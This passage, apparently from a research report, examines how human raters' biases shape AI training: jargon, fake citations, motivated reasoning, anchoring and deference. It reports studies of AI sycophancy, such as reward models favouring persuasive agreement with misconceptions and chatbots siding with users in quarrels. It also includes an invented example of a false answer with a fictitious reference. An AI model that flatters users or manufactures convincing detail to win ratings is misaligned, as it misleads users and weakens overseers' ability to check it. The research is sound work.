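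A later experiment varied delivery and content separately. Discover reports that 207 students watched a lecture, rated it and took a test. Their ratings reflected how much content the lecture covered when the delivery was dull, but not when it was engaging. However, students who saw an engaging lecture did better on the test, so it was reasonable for them to give delivery some weight.

### When long words backfire

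Many writers try to look clever by using difficult words. Oppenheimer asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said yes. In his experiments, however, difficult words did not make writers seem more intelligent.

He first took excerpts from application essays for graduate study in English and made two altered versions of each, replacing either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt and decided whether to admit the applicant, on a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). The original versions averaged 0.67, those with a third of the words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

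Because clumsy substitutions could have made the essays worse, Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, students who read a simpler translation of Descartes rated the author as more intelligent than students who read a more complex one, whether or not they knew that the author was Descartes.

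Several of these results are statistically weak. The test statistic comparing the three versions of the application essays gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 9% of the time. Oppenheimer reports the p-value as below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The test statistic for the translation result gives about 0.06. A separate correlation between complexity and rejection in the first experiment did meet the threshold, and all the results are in the same direction. Together they are good evidence that needlessly long words don't help with readers like these, but weaker evidence of how much such words hurt.

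These findings seem to conflict with the experiments on neuroscience and equations, but the difference may depend on what readers blame for the difficulty. They may admire a writer for mastering a subject they think is hard, but they mark the writer down if they think the writing has made an easy subject hard. An essay about wanting to study novels doesn't need obscure vocabulary, whereas a reader with little mathematics may assume that an equation would make sense to someone better trained.

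In the closest test of this idea, 27 students read an application essay either in normal print or in faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent, at 5.0 against 4.0. Oppenheimer thinks they knew the low toner was making the essay hard to read and overcorrected for it. In an earlier experiment, difficulty caused by an awkward font had lowered ratings, but the cause was less obvious to readers. So what people blame for difficulty can change their judgment, but readers in these experiments had no reason to blame the subject matter.

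The dissertation abstract and the Descartes passage also count against the explanation, because readers could easily have blamed the subject for the difficulty in both cases, yet they still preferred the simpler text. How the researchers changed the texts may matter as much. Oppenheimer made the whole passage harder to read without adding content, whereas Weisberg's team and Eriksson added one sentence that looked like extra evidence and left the rest as readable as before. Oppenheimer also mostly asked about the writer's intelligence, while the others asked about the quality of the explanation or research.

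If that is the reason, a model would gain the most approval by using a few technical terms in otherwise smooth prose, and much less by writing densely. This fits the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, where tone affected the number of factual errors crowdworkers marked much more than complex language did.

### Citations that readers don't check

The best evidence on references in model answers comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. Between March and May 2025, they collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from 13 models that could search the web. They analysed the votes with the extended Bradley-Terry formula that LMSYS used for style. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, so if two models were equally strong, an answer with one unit more citations on the study's normalized scale would win about 55% of the time.

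Citing more sources can improve an answer, so Miroyan and colleagues tested whether users rewarded only useful citations. They used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim attached to it in about 800 conversations. Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29, which both translate into a win rate of about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

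The similarity of the first two numbers is easy to overinterpret. The analysis is correlational, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims, some of them useful. The "irrelevant" label also covers everything from fabricated connections to claims that depart only subtly from the source. Still, this is stronger evidence of bias than a general preference for length, because it is hard to see what a reader gains from a citation that doesn't support its claim.

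Users responded to more than the number of links. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models but generally won more votes. Answers that cited community blogs, social media or technology sites such as Stack Overflow won slightly more often, while answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for a news query. In such cases, users had a sensible reason to dislike the citation.

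An experiment can assign citations at random, so that better answers don't tend to have more of them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from search results relevant to the answer, while others got unrelated links from earlier participants' questions.

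Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so in this setting a single citation seems to have produced most of the increase in trust.

Ding and colleagues say that even random citations raised trust, but their published figures don't establish this. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.268 points below relevant ones, which puts random citations only about 0.13 points above none. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The experiment does give good evidence that citations raise trust and that people partly notice when citations are irrelevant.

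Participants could see a link's address by holding the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. They must have opened and read the sources even less often. They checked more often when they trusted an answer less. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. But finding an irrelevant link did not significantly lower their trust in the chatbot's next few answers.

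The participants wrote their own questions and rated one answer at a time, so this study doesn't show how much a random citation would sway a paid rater choosing between two answers. A direct test would add a fake reference to one answer and leave everything else the same. Chen and colleagues developed a method like this in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted it for AI judges, using book citations, website references and quotations from famous people.

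### One wrong answer in two versions

A false explanation of the seasons shows how these signals change a rater's job. In plain words, it might read:

> Summers in Europe are warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun then.

With jargon, exact figures and a reference, it becomes:

> European summers are warm because of orbital eccentricity. At perihelion, the Earth is 147.1 million km from the Sun, about 3.3% closer than at aphelion, and insolation peaks accordingly, as Marchetti and Lowe (2016) demonstrated.

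Both versions are wrong for the same reason. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the European winter, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. To reject the plain version, a rater has to check one thing, the time of year when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The technical version gives her much more to do:

1. Find out what eccentricity, perihelion, aphelion and insolation mean. The answer uses all four terms correctly.
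2. Check the distance and the percentage. Both are right.
3. Look for the paper by Marchetti and Lowe. It is fictitious, but a failed search could also mean that the paper is obscure or behind a paywall.
4. If the paper existed, read enough of it to see whether it supported the claim.
5. Check when perihelion occurs. Only this settles the question.

A rater with two minutes might check the distance, find it correct and trust the answer more. Accurate details can make a false conclusion more convincing, particularly when they are easier to check than the conclusion. Counting correct statements would not help much either, since most statements in the technical version are true.

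The jargon does help a careful rater, because "perihelion" is a good search term and almost any page about it will give the date. Technical detail makes an answer easier to refute if the rater checks the right part of it, but more convincing otherwise.

### Which experts resist

Subject knowledge offered the best protection in these experiments. Neuroscientists were not persuaded by irrelevant neuroscience, and people with technical degrees did not rate research higher when it included a meaningless equation. General education seems to help much less. All of Eriksson's participants had postgraduate degrees, and in Ding and colleagues' study, education had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the answers or how often they checked the citations.

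A little knowledge of a field may not be enough to protect evaluators from its jargon. The students in the 2008 experiment were taking a neuroscience class, and irrelevant neuroscience still improved their opinion of bad explanations. They presumably recognized the vocabulary but could not yet tell when it added nothing to an explanation. However, there were only 22 of these students, and the biology students in Väth and colleagues' classroom reacted differently.

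Oppenheimer conjectures that experts can also be biased in favour of their own field's language, because they find familiar jargon easy to read and might take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. A cardiologist might then prefer a technical answer to an equally accurate plain one, even if the question came from a patient. Oppenheimer's experiments, however, tested only students.

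Expertise helps evaluators least when they check references. A specialist may recognize the major papers in her area, but she can't know from memory whether a recent paper exists or whether page 12 of a long report supports a particular sentence. She has to open the source like anyone else.

Developers who hire educated raters gain some protection against misleading jargon only if they also match the raters to the subject. A chemist who can spot an absurd reaction mechanism may still be impressed by a misused legal term. InstructGPT's raters judged answers on whatever subjects the prompts raised.

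## Motivated reasoning and the preference for agreement

Whether an answer agrees with its reader depends on what the reader believes, while fluent prose, a confident tone, length and jargon look much the same to everyone. If an answer says that the death penalty deters murder, raters who already believe this may rate its quality higher than raters who disagree do.

One possible cause is motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion changes how a person reasons about it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished between wanting to be accurate and wanting a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate rely more on the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion rely more on those they consider most likely to produce it. Wanting a conclusion can affect which facts people look for and how strictly they test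 them.

Kunda also argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A language model may weaken this limit by writing the justification for them.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, can occur even when a person doesn't want the belief to be true. A patient who dreads a diagnosis but expects it may notice every symptom that fits. People also judge answers by what they know. A pharmacist who knows that the usual dose of a drug is 20 mg will doubt an answer that gives 200 mg, whatever she would like to be true. Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and prior knowledge all lead a rater to accept an answer that agrees with her and look for faults in one that doesn't, so her ratings alone don't show which of them is the cause.

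### When doubting contrary evidence is reasonable

A person with good reasons for a belief should be more sceptical of evidence against it than of evidence for it. Suppose she is 90% sure of a claim and reads a study that tests it. She thinks there is an even chance that the study is sound. If it is, its result is correct; otherwise, its result is equally likely to be right or wrong.

By Bayes' theorem, the study has about a 64% chance of being sound if it supports the claim, but only about 17% if it contradicts it. So an evaluator should rate two studies with identical methods but opposite results very differently, even if she doesn't care whether the claim is true.

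The contrary study should still lower her belief from 90% to 75%. If she reads one study on each side, they should cancel out and leave her at 90%. A low rating for contrary evidence is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning. It is harder to explain why someone would become surer of a belief after reading equally good evidence on both sides.

Researchers can separate the two explanations more directly by randomly assigning people a stake in the answer. The groups then start with the same knowledge on average and differ only in what they want to be true.

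### Capital punishment and mixed evidence

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on this question in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe and repeat the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

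Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a difference between the methods couldn't explain the results. Students rated each study from −8 to 8 and reported how far their views had shifted.

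The replication used the same procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. The first two rows of the table show how convincing people found each study. The last row shows how far they said they had moved towards supporting capital punishment.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
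| Study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Self-reported shift | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Lord and his co-authors called the pattern in the ratings "biased assimilation" and the opposite shifts in attitude "attitude polarization". Their students' attitudes didn't diverge immediately. After seeing only the result of the study that found no deterrence, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment. After reading the study's details and some criticisms of it, they reported being 0.7 points more in favour than before. This fits Kunda's limit, since the criticisms gave them a reason to dismiss the finding. In the replication, however, supporters reported almost no movement even after seeing only the result.

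The evidence for polarization is weak. Everyone read both studies, so the experiment had no control group, and the students estimated their own change of opinion. Guess and Coppock report that no replication that measured opinions before and after reading has found polarization. In their own larger experiment, they randomly assigned people different mixtures of the two kinds of study. People on both sides tended to update towards the evidence they received.

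They found much the same with videos about the US minimum wage. The largest dose of videos in favour of raising it increased Democrats' preferred wage by about $1.51 and Republicans' by about $0.80. The largest dose of videos against raising it lowered Democrats' preferred wage by about $1.38 and Republicans' by about $1.05.

For preference data, the ratings matter more than the shifts in belief, and the rating results replicated well. An answer that contradicts a rater may partly persuade her and still get a low rating, which the reward model would then learn from.

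The same bias appears when people judge arguments. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They also argued against opposing arguments but accepted supportive ones uncritically, a pattern Taber and Lodge call disconfirmation bias.

Checking opposing arguments more closely can be a sensible use of time if they really are more likely to be wrong. But a rater who does this will find more of the errors in answers she disagrees with. If two answers contain equally serious mistakes, the one that agrees with her will tend to look more accurate.

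### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had used to train its early reward models. They had GPT-4 compare about 15,000 pairs of replies from the dataset's helpfulness portion and judge which reply in each pair was more truthful, better written, more empathetic and so on. GPT-4 also judged which reply agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated and, separately, with those the user had implied.

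The researchers used 23 such features to predict which reply the crowdworkers had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a1·f1 + a2·f2 + … + a23·f23)

Each f is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. Each a is the feature's weight, estimated from the choices. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

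No single feature had a large effect. The strongest changed a reply's probability of winning by about 6 percentage points, so a reply with that feature would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some checks. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

Agreement may have predicted choices so well for several reasons. The crowdworkers held these conversations themselves, so some may have favoured replies that matched their own opinions. But the questions covered preferences as well as beliefs. If a user says she is vegetarian, a recipe for beef stew agrees less with her preferences and is also a worse answer. Many of the users' beliefs were presumably true, so replies that agreed with them could also be more truthful. The analysis adjusts for truthfulness,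 but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which reply was more truthful.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score replies from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). On two sets of test examples, the grader matched human verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92% and 93% of the time.

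The preference for agreement was measured as the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The other two datasets were Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which collected ratings from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

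| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the claim that models learn to flatter from human feedback because people generally reward agreement. The troubling exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid.

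The exact size of that gap is uncertain. The published table gives no margins of error and includes any category with more than 100 comparisons. With about 100 comparisons, the margin would be roughly 13 points in either direction. The grader also had to judge which moral claims were invalid, and a voter might reasonably disagree with its judgments.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preference for agreement was stronger when users seemed less open to disagreement. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern if those users were choosing the replies. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since a blunt challenge may be a poor way to help someone who isn't ready to hear it.

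### Convincing agreement and correct answers

Sharma and his co-authors also tested whether agreement could beat a correct answer. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest generated with GPT-4's help. One was that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

The researchers wrote a short correction and had a model write a longer one that explained the mistake. They also had the model write 4,096 replies agreeing with the user and picked the one that a reward model scored highest, so the agreement in the test was unusually persuasive.

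The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. Sycophancy may not account for all of that, because the persuasive explanation also had more detail than the bare denial. The reward model usually scored a longer correction above the agreement, but on the hardest group of misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time.

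These percentages measure human choices only indirectly, since Claude 2's reward model learned from AI judgments as well as human ones. In a separate test, five crowdworkers without internet access compared each agreeing reply with the longer correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true, in which case the agreeing reply was the accurate one.

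The crowdworkers had not asked the questions and had no obvious reason to want the misconceptions to be true. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that persuasive writing can fool people who can't check a claim than that people prefer agreement. A reference book or an internet search might solve much of the problem for raters like these.

### Rating an AI that takes one's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people rate an AI that tells them this. In one experiment, 804 people imagined having written one of four posts about a personal dispute. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read a reply that either sided with the writer or said the writer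 was in the wrong.

In a second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

In both experiments, participants trusted the agreeing AI more, rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Those who discussed a real conflict with the agreeing AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disagreeing one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

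The comparison probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to honest advice. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the disagreeing AI to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whereas a fair adviser would often find fault on both sides. They had also chosen ambiguous disputes, so the critical AI may sometimes have been unfair, and participants may have had good reason to rate it low.

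The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because the critical replies matched the verdict of Reddit users, but participants still rated those replies lower. This is better evidence that people can prefer agreement to a sounder answer, although Reddit users' verdict is an imperfect standard for who was right.

People don't seem to recognize the flattery reliably. In their written impressions, participants called the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disagreeing one. But each participant saw only one AI, so none could notice that another AI would have taken the opposite side. A rater who sees two conflicting replies has a better chance of spotting the flattery.

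Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment to the version of their research published in *Science*, telling 801 people that a reply came from either a person or an AI. The stated source did not significantly change the reply's effect on people's belief that they were right or on their willingness to make amends. Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, so users may be most vulnerable to flattery when they mistake it for an impartial opinion.

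Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may value flattery less once they recognize it, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

### Users and annotators

Users who rate replies to their own questions often have a stake in the answer, while annotators who rate strangers' conversations often don't, though they may still have strong opinions about the subject. This difference affects what a model learns, even if both kinds of rater are equally biased.

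Suppose half of a group of raters support capital punishment and half oppose it. When two answers are equally good, each rater has a 60% chance of picking the one that agrees with her. If the raters judge strangers' conversations, an answer favouring capital punishment wins 60% of the time with supporters and 40% with opponents. That averages 50%, so their biases cancel out.

If the same people rate replies to their own questions, the answer that agrees with the questioner wins 60% of the time, whichever side she is on. A reward model that can infer her opinion from the conversation would then learn to agree with whoever is asking. The raters hold opposite views but make the same error of favoring agreement, so their biases no longer cancel out.

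Annotators' biases don't always cancel out. If 70% of annotators supported capital punishment, the answer favouring it would win 54% of the time. Training would then push the model slightly towards the majority's opinion, including in conversations with users who disagree with it.

The evidence on whether a personal stake strengthens the bias is mixed. Cheng and her co-authors found the same 9% increase in quality ratings for imagined conflicts and real ones. This is weak evidence against a large effect of personal stakes, because the two experiments used different disputes and replies, and the one with imagined conflicts asked people to put themselves in the writer's place.

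The preference data offers some support for an effect. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points for claims of little consequence to 16.3 points for highly consequential ones. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were paid to have conversations, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how consequential a claim was, not how much the rater wanted it to be true, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

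Having a stake in the answer can also make people want it to be accurate. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together may hope to hear yes, but she has a strong reason to find out if the answer is no. A programmer may like being told that his code is correct, but he will find out whether it is when he runs it. The bias should therefore be strongest when a user wants a particular answer, can't easily check it and won't soon suffer if it's wrong. Examples include questions about who was to blame for a quarrel or whether a novel is any good.

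On such questions, user ratings and public votes probably reward sycophancy more than paid comparisons do. The danger became widely known in April 2025, when people complained that an update to GPT-4o was too flattering. Paid annotators are safer in this respect, but they know less about the user's situation and may mistake a tactful reply for a sycophantic one.

A direct test would show two replies to a false claim, one agreeing with it and one correcting it, to both the user who made the claim and an annotator with no stake in it. The test would need claims with gold labels and annotators who knew as much about the subject as the users did. If the users still chose the agreeing reply more often than the annotators did, that would be good evidence that their stake in the answer was the cause. The test would also help settle whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the replies,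 a question Lambert traces to Schulman.

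## Anchoring and confirmation bias when the rater sees the answer first

A rater with no opinion on a question can form one from the model's answer. She usually has to read the answer before judging it, so the claim she is checking may already have shaped her idea of what is true. The simplest way this can happen is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number she has just considered.

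### Estimates that start from a wheel

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65, although everyone had watched the wheel produce the number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

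People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Raters might similarly anchor on their early impression of an answer, which could add to the halo effect of a sound first paragraph, though this extrapolates from arithmetic to reading.

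Tversky and Kahneman also use anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In one experiment, most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red rather than on drawing a single red marble from a bag that was half red, even though the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. If people start from the 90% and adjust too little, a rater who is 90% sure of each of seven claims in a long answer may be far too sure that the whole answer is right.

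### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. Someone who starts at 65% decides that this is too high, moves down and stops too soon. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed instead that the comparison changes what people remember. Asking whether the share is above or below 65% brings to mind facts that fit a high share, such as how many countries Africa has, and people then use those facts in their estimate. *Variations on anchoring* traces this selective recall to "positive hypothesis testing", the habit of testing an idea by looking for evidence that supports it. On this account, anchoring is close to confirmation bias in what people recall.

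Anchoring is well documented. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gathers data from 96 anchoring studies and describes the effect as a bias towards previously considered numbers. But a person may have to notice the number. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two large preregistered experiments that found no sign of anchoring on numbers shown too briefly for people to notice.

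The explanations for anchoring have held up less well. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* lists a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues whose title reports failures to replicate a key result of the selective recall theory. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor. A third theory holds that the anchor distorts the scale, so that after thinking about 65%, a person uses a higher number to express the same impression. *Anchoring without scale distortion* describes a test that put several other comparisons on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. If the theory were right, the anchor should have lost its effect, but the paper's title suggests that it didn't.

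*Variations on anchoring* describes the mechanism behind anchoring as still debated, and how best to correct raters depends on that mechanism. Prompting them to think of contrary facts should help if anchoring comes from selective recall, but it would help less if the cause is a distorted scale.

### Three ways an answer can bias its own check

Suppose a model writes that the usual dose of a drug is 40 mg, and the correct dose is 20 mg. A rater who doesn't know the dose might guess 35 mg because the 40 anchored her. This could happen even if she thought the model was unreliable, since even a number from a wheel of fortune, which has no authority, can anchor people's guesses.

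Confirmation bias would affect how she checks the answer. She might search for the drug's name with "40 mg", find a page that recommends 40 mg for a different illness, and stop there. Unlike the raters in the previous section, she gets her belief from the answer itself and need not want it to be true.

Automation bias depends on what the rater thinks of the source. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe it as assuming that a machine's solutions are correct and paying too little attention to contradictory information. A rater who has seen the model get twenty doses right may not look up the next one, or may find a reference that gives a different dose and assume the reference is out of date.

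The same mistaken approval can therefore come from any of the three, and we can't tell which from the final rating alone. To tell them apart, it helps to know what the rater believed before she saw the answer, after she read it and after she checked it.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues collected those three judgments. They used Upwork to recruit 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom, all of whom had already completed a miniature version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and its two options differed by a single word. Experts wrote or adapted the questions so that participants couldn't find the answers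 by pasting the question into a search engine.

For each question, a participant:

1. set a slider to show how likely she thought each answer was;
2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
3. set the slider again;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI;
5. set the slider a final time.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the funeral sentence, one of these questions was about the exact translation of a disputed word.

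The guidelines didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference well within chance. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidelines did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. That gap disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 extra for each correct answer.

Neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong and even in the group with the bonus. But the odds they gave the answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. For example, if their odds on a wrong answer doubled, raising their confidence from 50% to 67%, their odds on a right one would roughly quadruple, raising their confidence from 50% to 80%.

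Research also increased the odds that participants gave to the correct answer, by a factor of about 2.2 in the group without guidelines. Much of this increase could come from trusting GPT-4 more, rather than from successful checking. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a person who spotted no errors and simply doubled her odds on every GPT-4 answer would raise her odds on the correct answer by about 40% on a geometric average.

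The guidelines may have failed because they were mediocre. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The guidelines also made participants move less towards GPT-4's right answers than those without guidelines did, but just as far towards its wrong ones.

### Was it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. Participants' notes support this. Several became surer of a wrong answer because their searches had found no evidence against it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

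Searching for errors and finding none is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of an answer, and thinks her research would find a contradiction 30% of the time if the answer were wrong and 5% of the time if it were right. By Bayes' theorem, finding nothing should make her about 80% sure, so a participant can reasonably become more confident in a single wrong answer.

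Her average confidence over many wrong answers should still fall. She would find a contradiction in 30% of them, which should leave her only 33% sure of those, and she would be 80% sure of the rest, for an average of about 66%. The participants' average rose instead. Either they gave too much weight to supporting evidence, or research on these 12 questions was more misleading than they had reason to expect. The second is realistic because whatever led GPT-4 to the wrong answer may also be common online. Researchers could separate the two by comparing how confident people become in the same wrong answers with and without seeing a model endorse them.

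The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), provides limited evidence of how people would have done without GPT-4. It includes ten people who answered the questions using only web searches. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others got only 24 and 28.

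The group was small and participants weren't randomly assigned to it, so its average is uncertain. The difference in spread still deserves attention, because if seeing the model's answer pulls weak and strong researchers towards the same verdicts, it also pulls them towards the same mistakes. Ten raters who research a question separately can outvote one another's errors, but this is harder when they all start from the same wrong answer, because they are more likely to share it.

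Asking people for a first guess was not enough to prevent this, since all 106 participants recorded one before they saw GPT-4's answer. On unfamiliar law or an artificial language, they had little knowledge to base that guess on. The ten people without AI help did their research before they had any answer to defend.

### Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY, by talking to an imperfect chat model. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, many of them specialized. QuALITY's questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes, too little time to read the story.

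| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, accuracy | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| People alone, average confidence | 54% | 38% |
| People with the model, average confidence | 80% | 75% |

People working with the model did better than the model alone or people alone. The figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant on each task, who had done far better alone than the others, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model.

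Access to the model also raised participants' confidence, and on MMLU their confidence rose more than their accuracy. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find out what had produced the gains. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 5.6 messages before a wrong answer and 4.5 before a correct one, and they did best when they sent none. This is some evidence that the gains didn't come from cross-examining the model. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

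They suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. A made-up example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, so she gets 55% right alone. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she uses the model's answer only when she doesn't know her own, she gets 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%. These figures are close to the real MMLU results, even though the person in the example never examines the model's reasoning.

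The strategy catches errors only on questions the rater can already answer. Once a model answers all of those questions correctly, the strategy catches none of its errors. A better model would therefore make the rater more accurate, but she would no longer be useful as a check on it.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. They may have talked longer because a question was hard, and hard questions produce more wrong answers anyway. The strategy also can't explain the results on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories in advance, so participants had to get useful information out of the model, and conversation length made no difference to accuracy. Even on MMLU, some participants tried to protect themselves from the model's mistakes by asking for individual facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. One said this helped them "not get primed into believing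 false answers".

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether similar conversations would help with their own questions in law, medicine and Lojban, where participants had little knowledge to add. People who talked freely to GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. A variation that also showed participants arguments for both answers is one of the attempts to correct raters' biases.

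### Reasonable deference is a poor check

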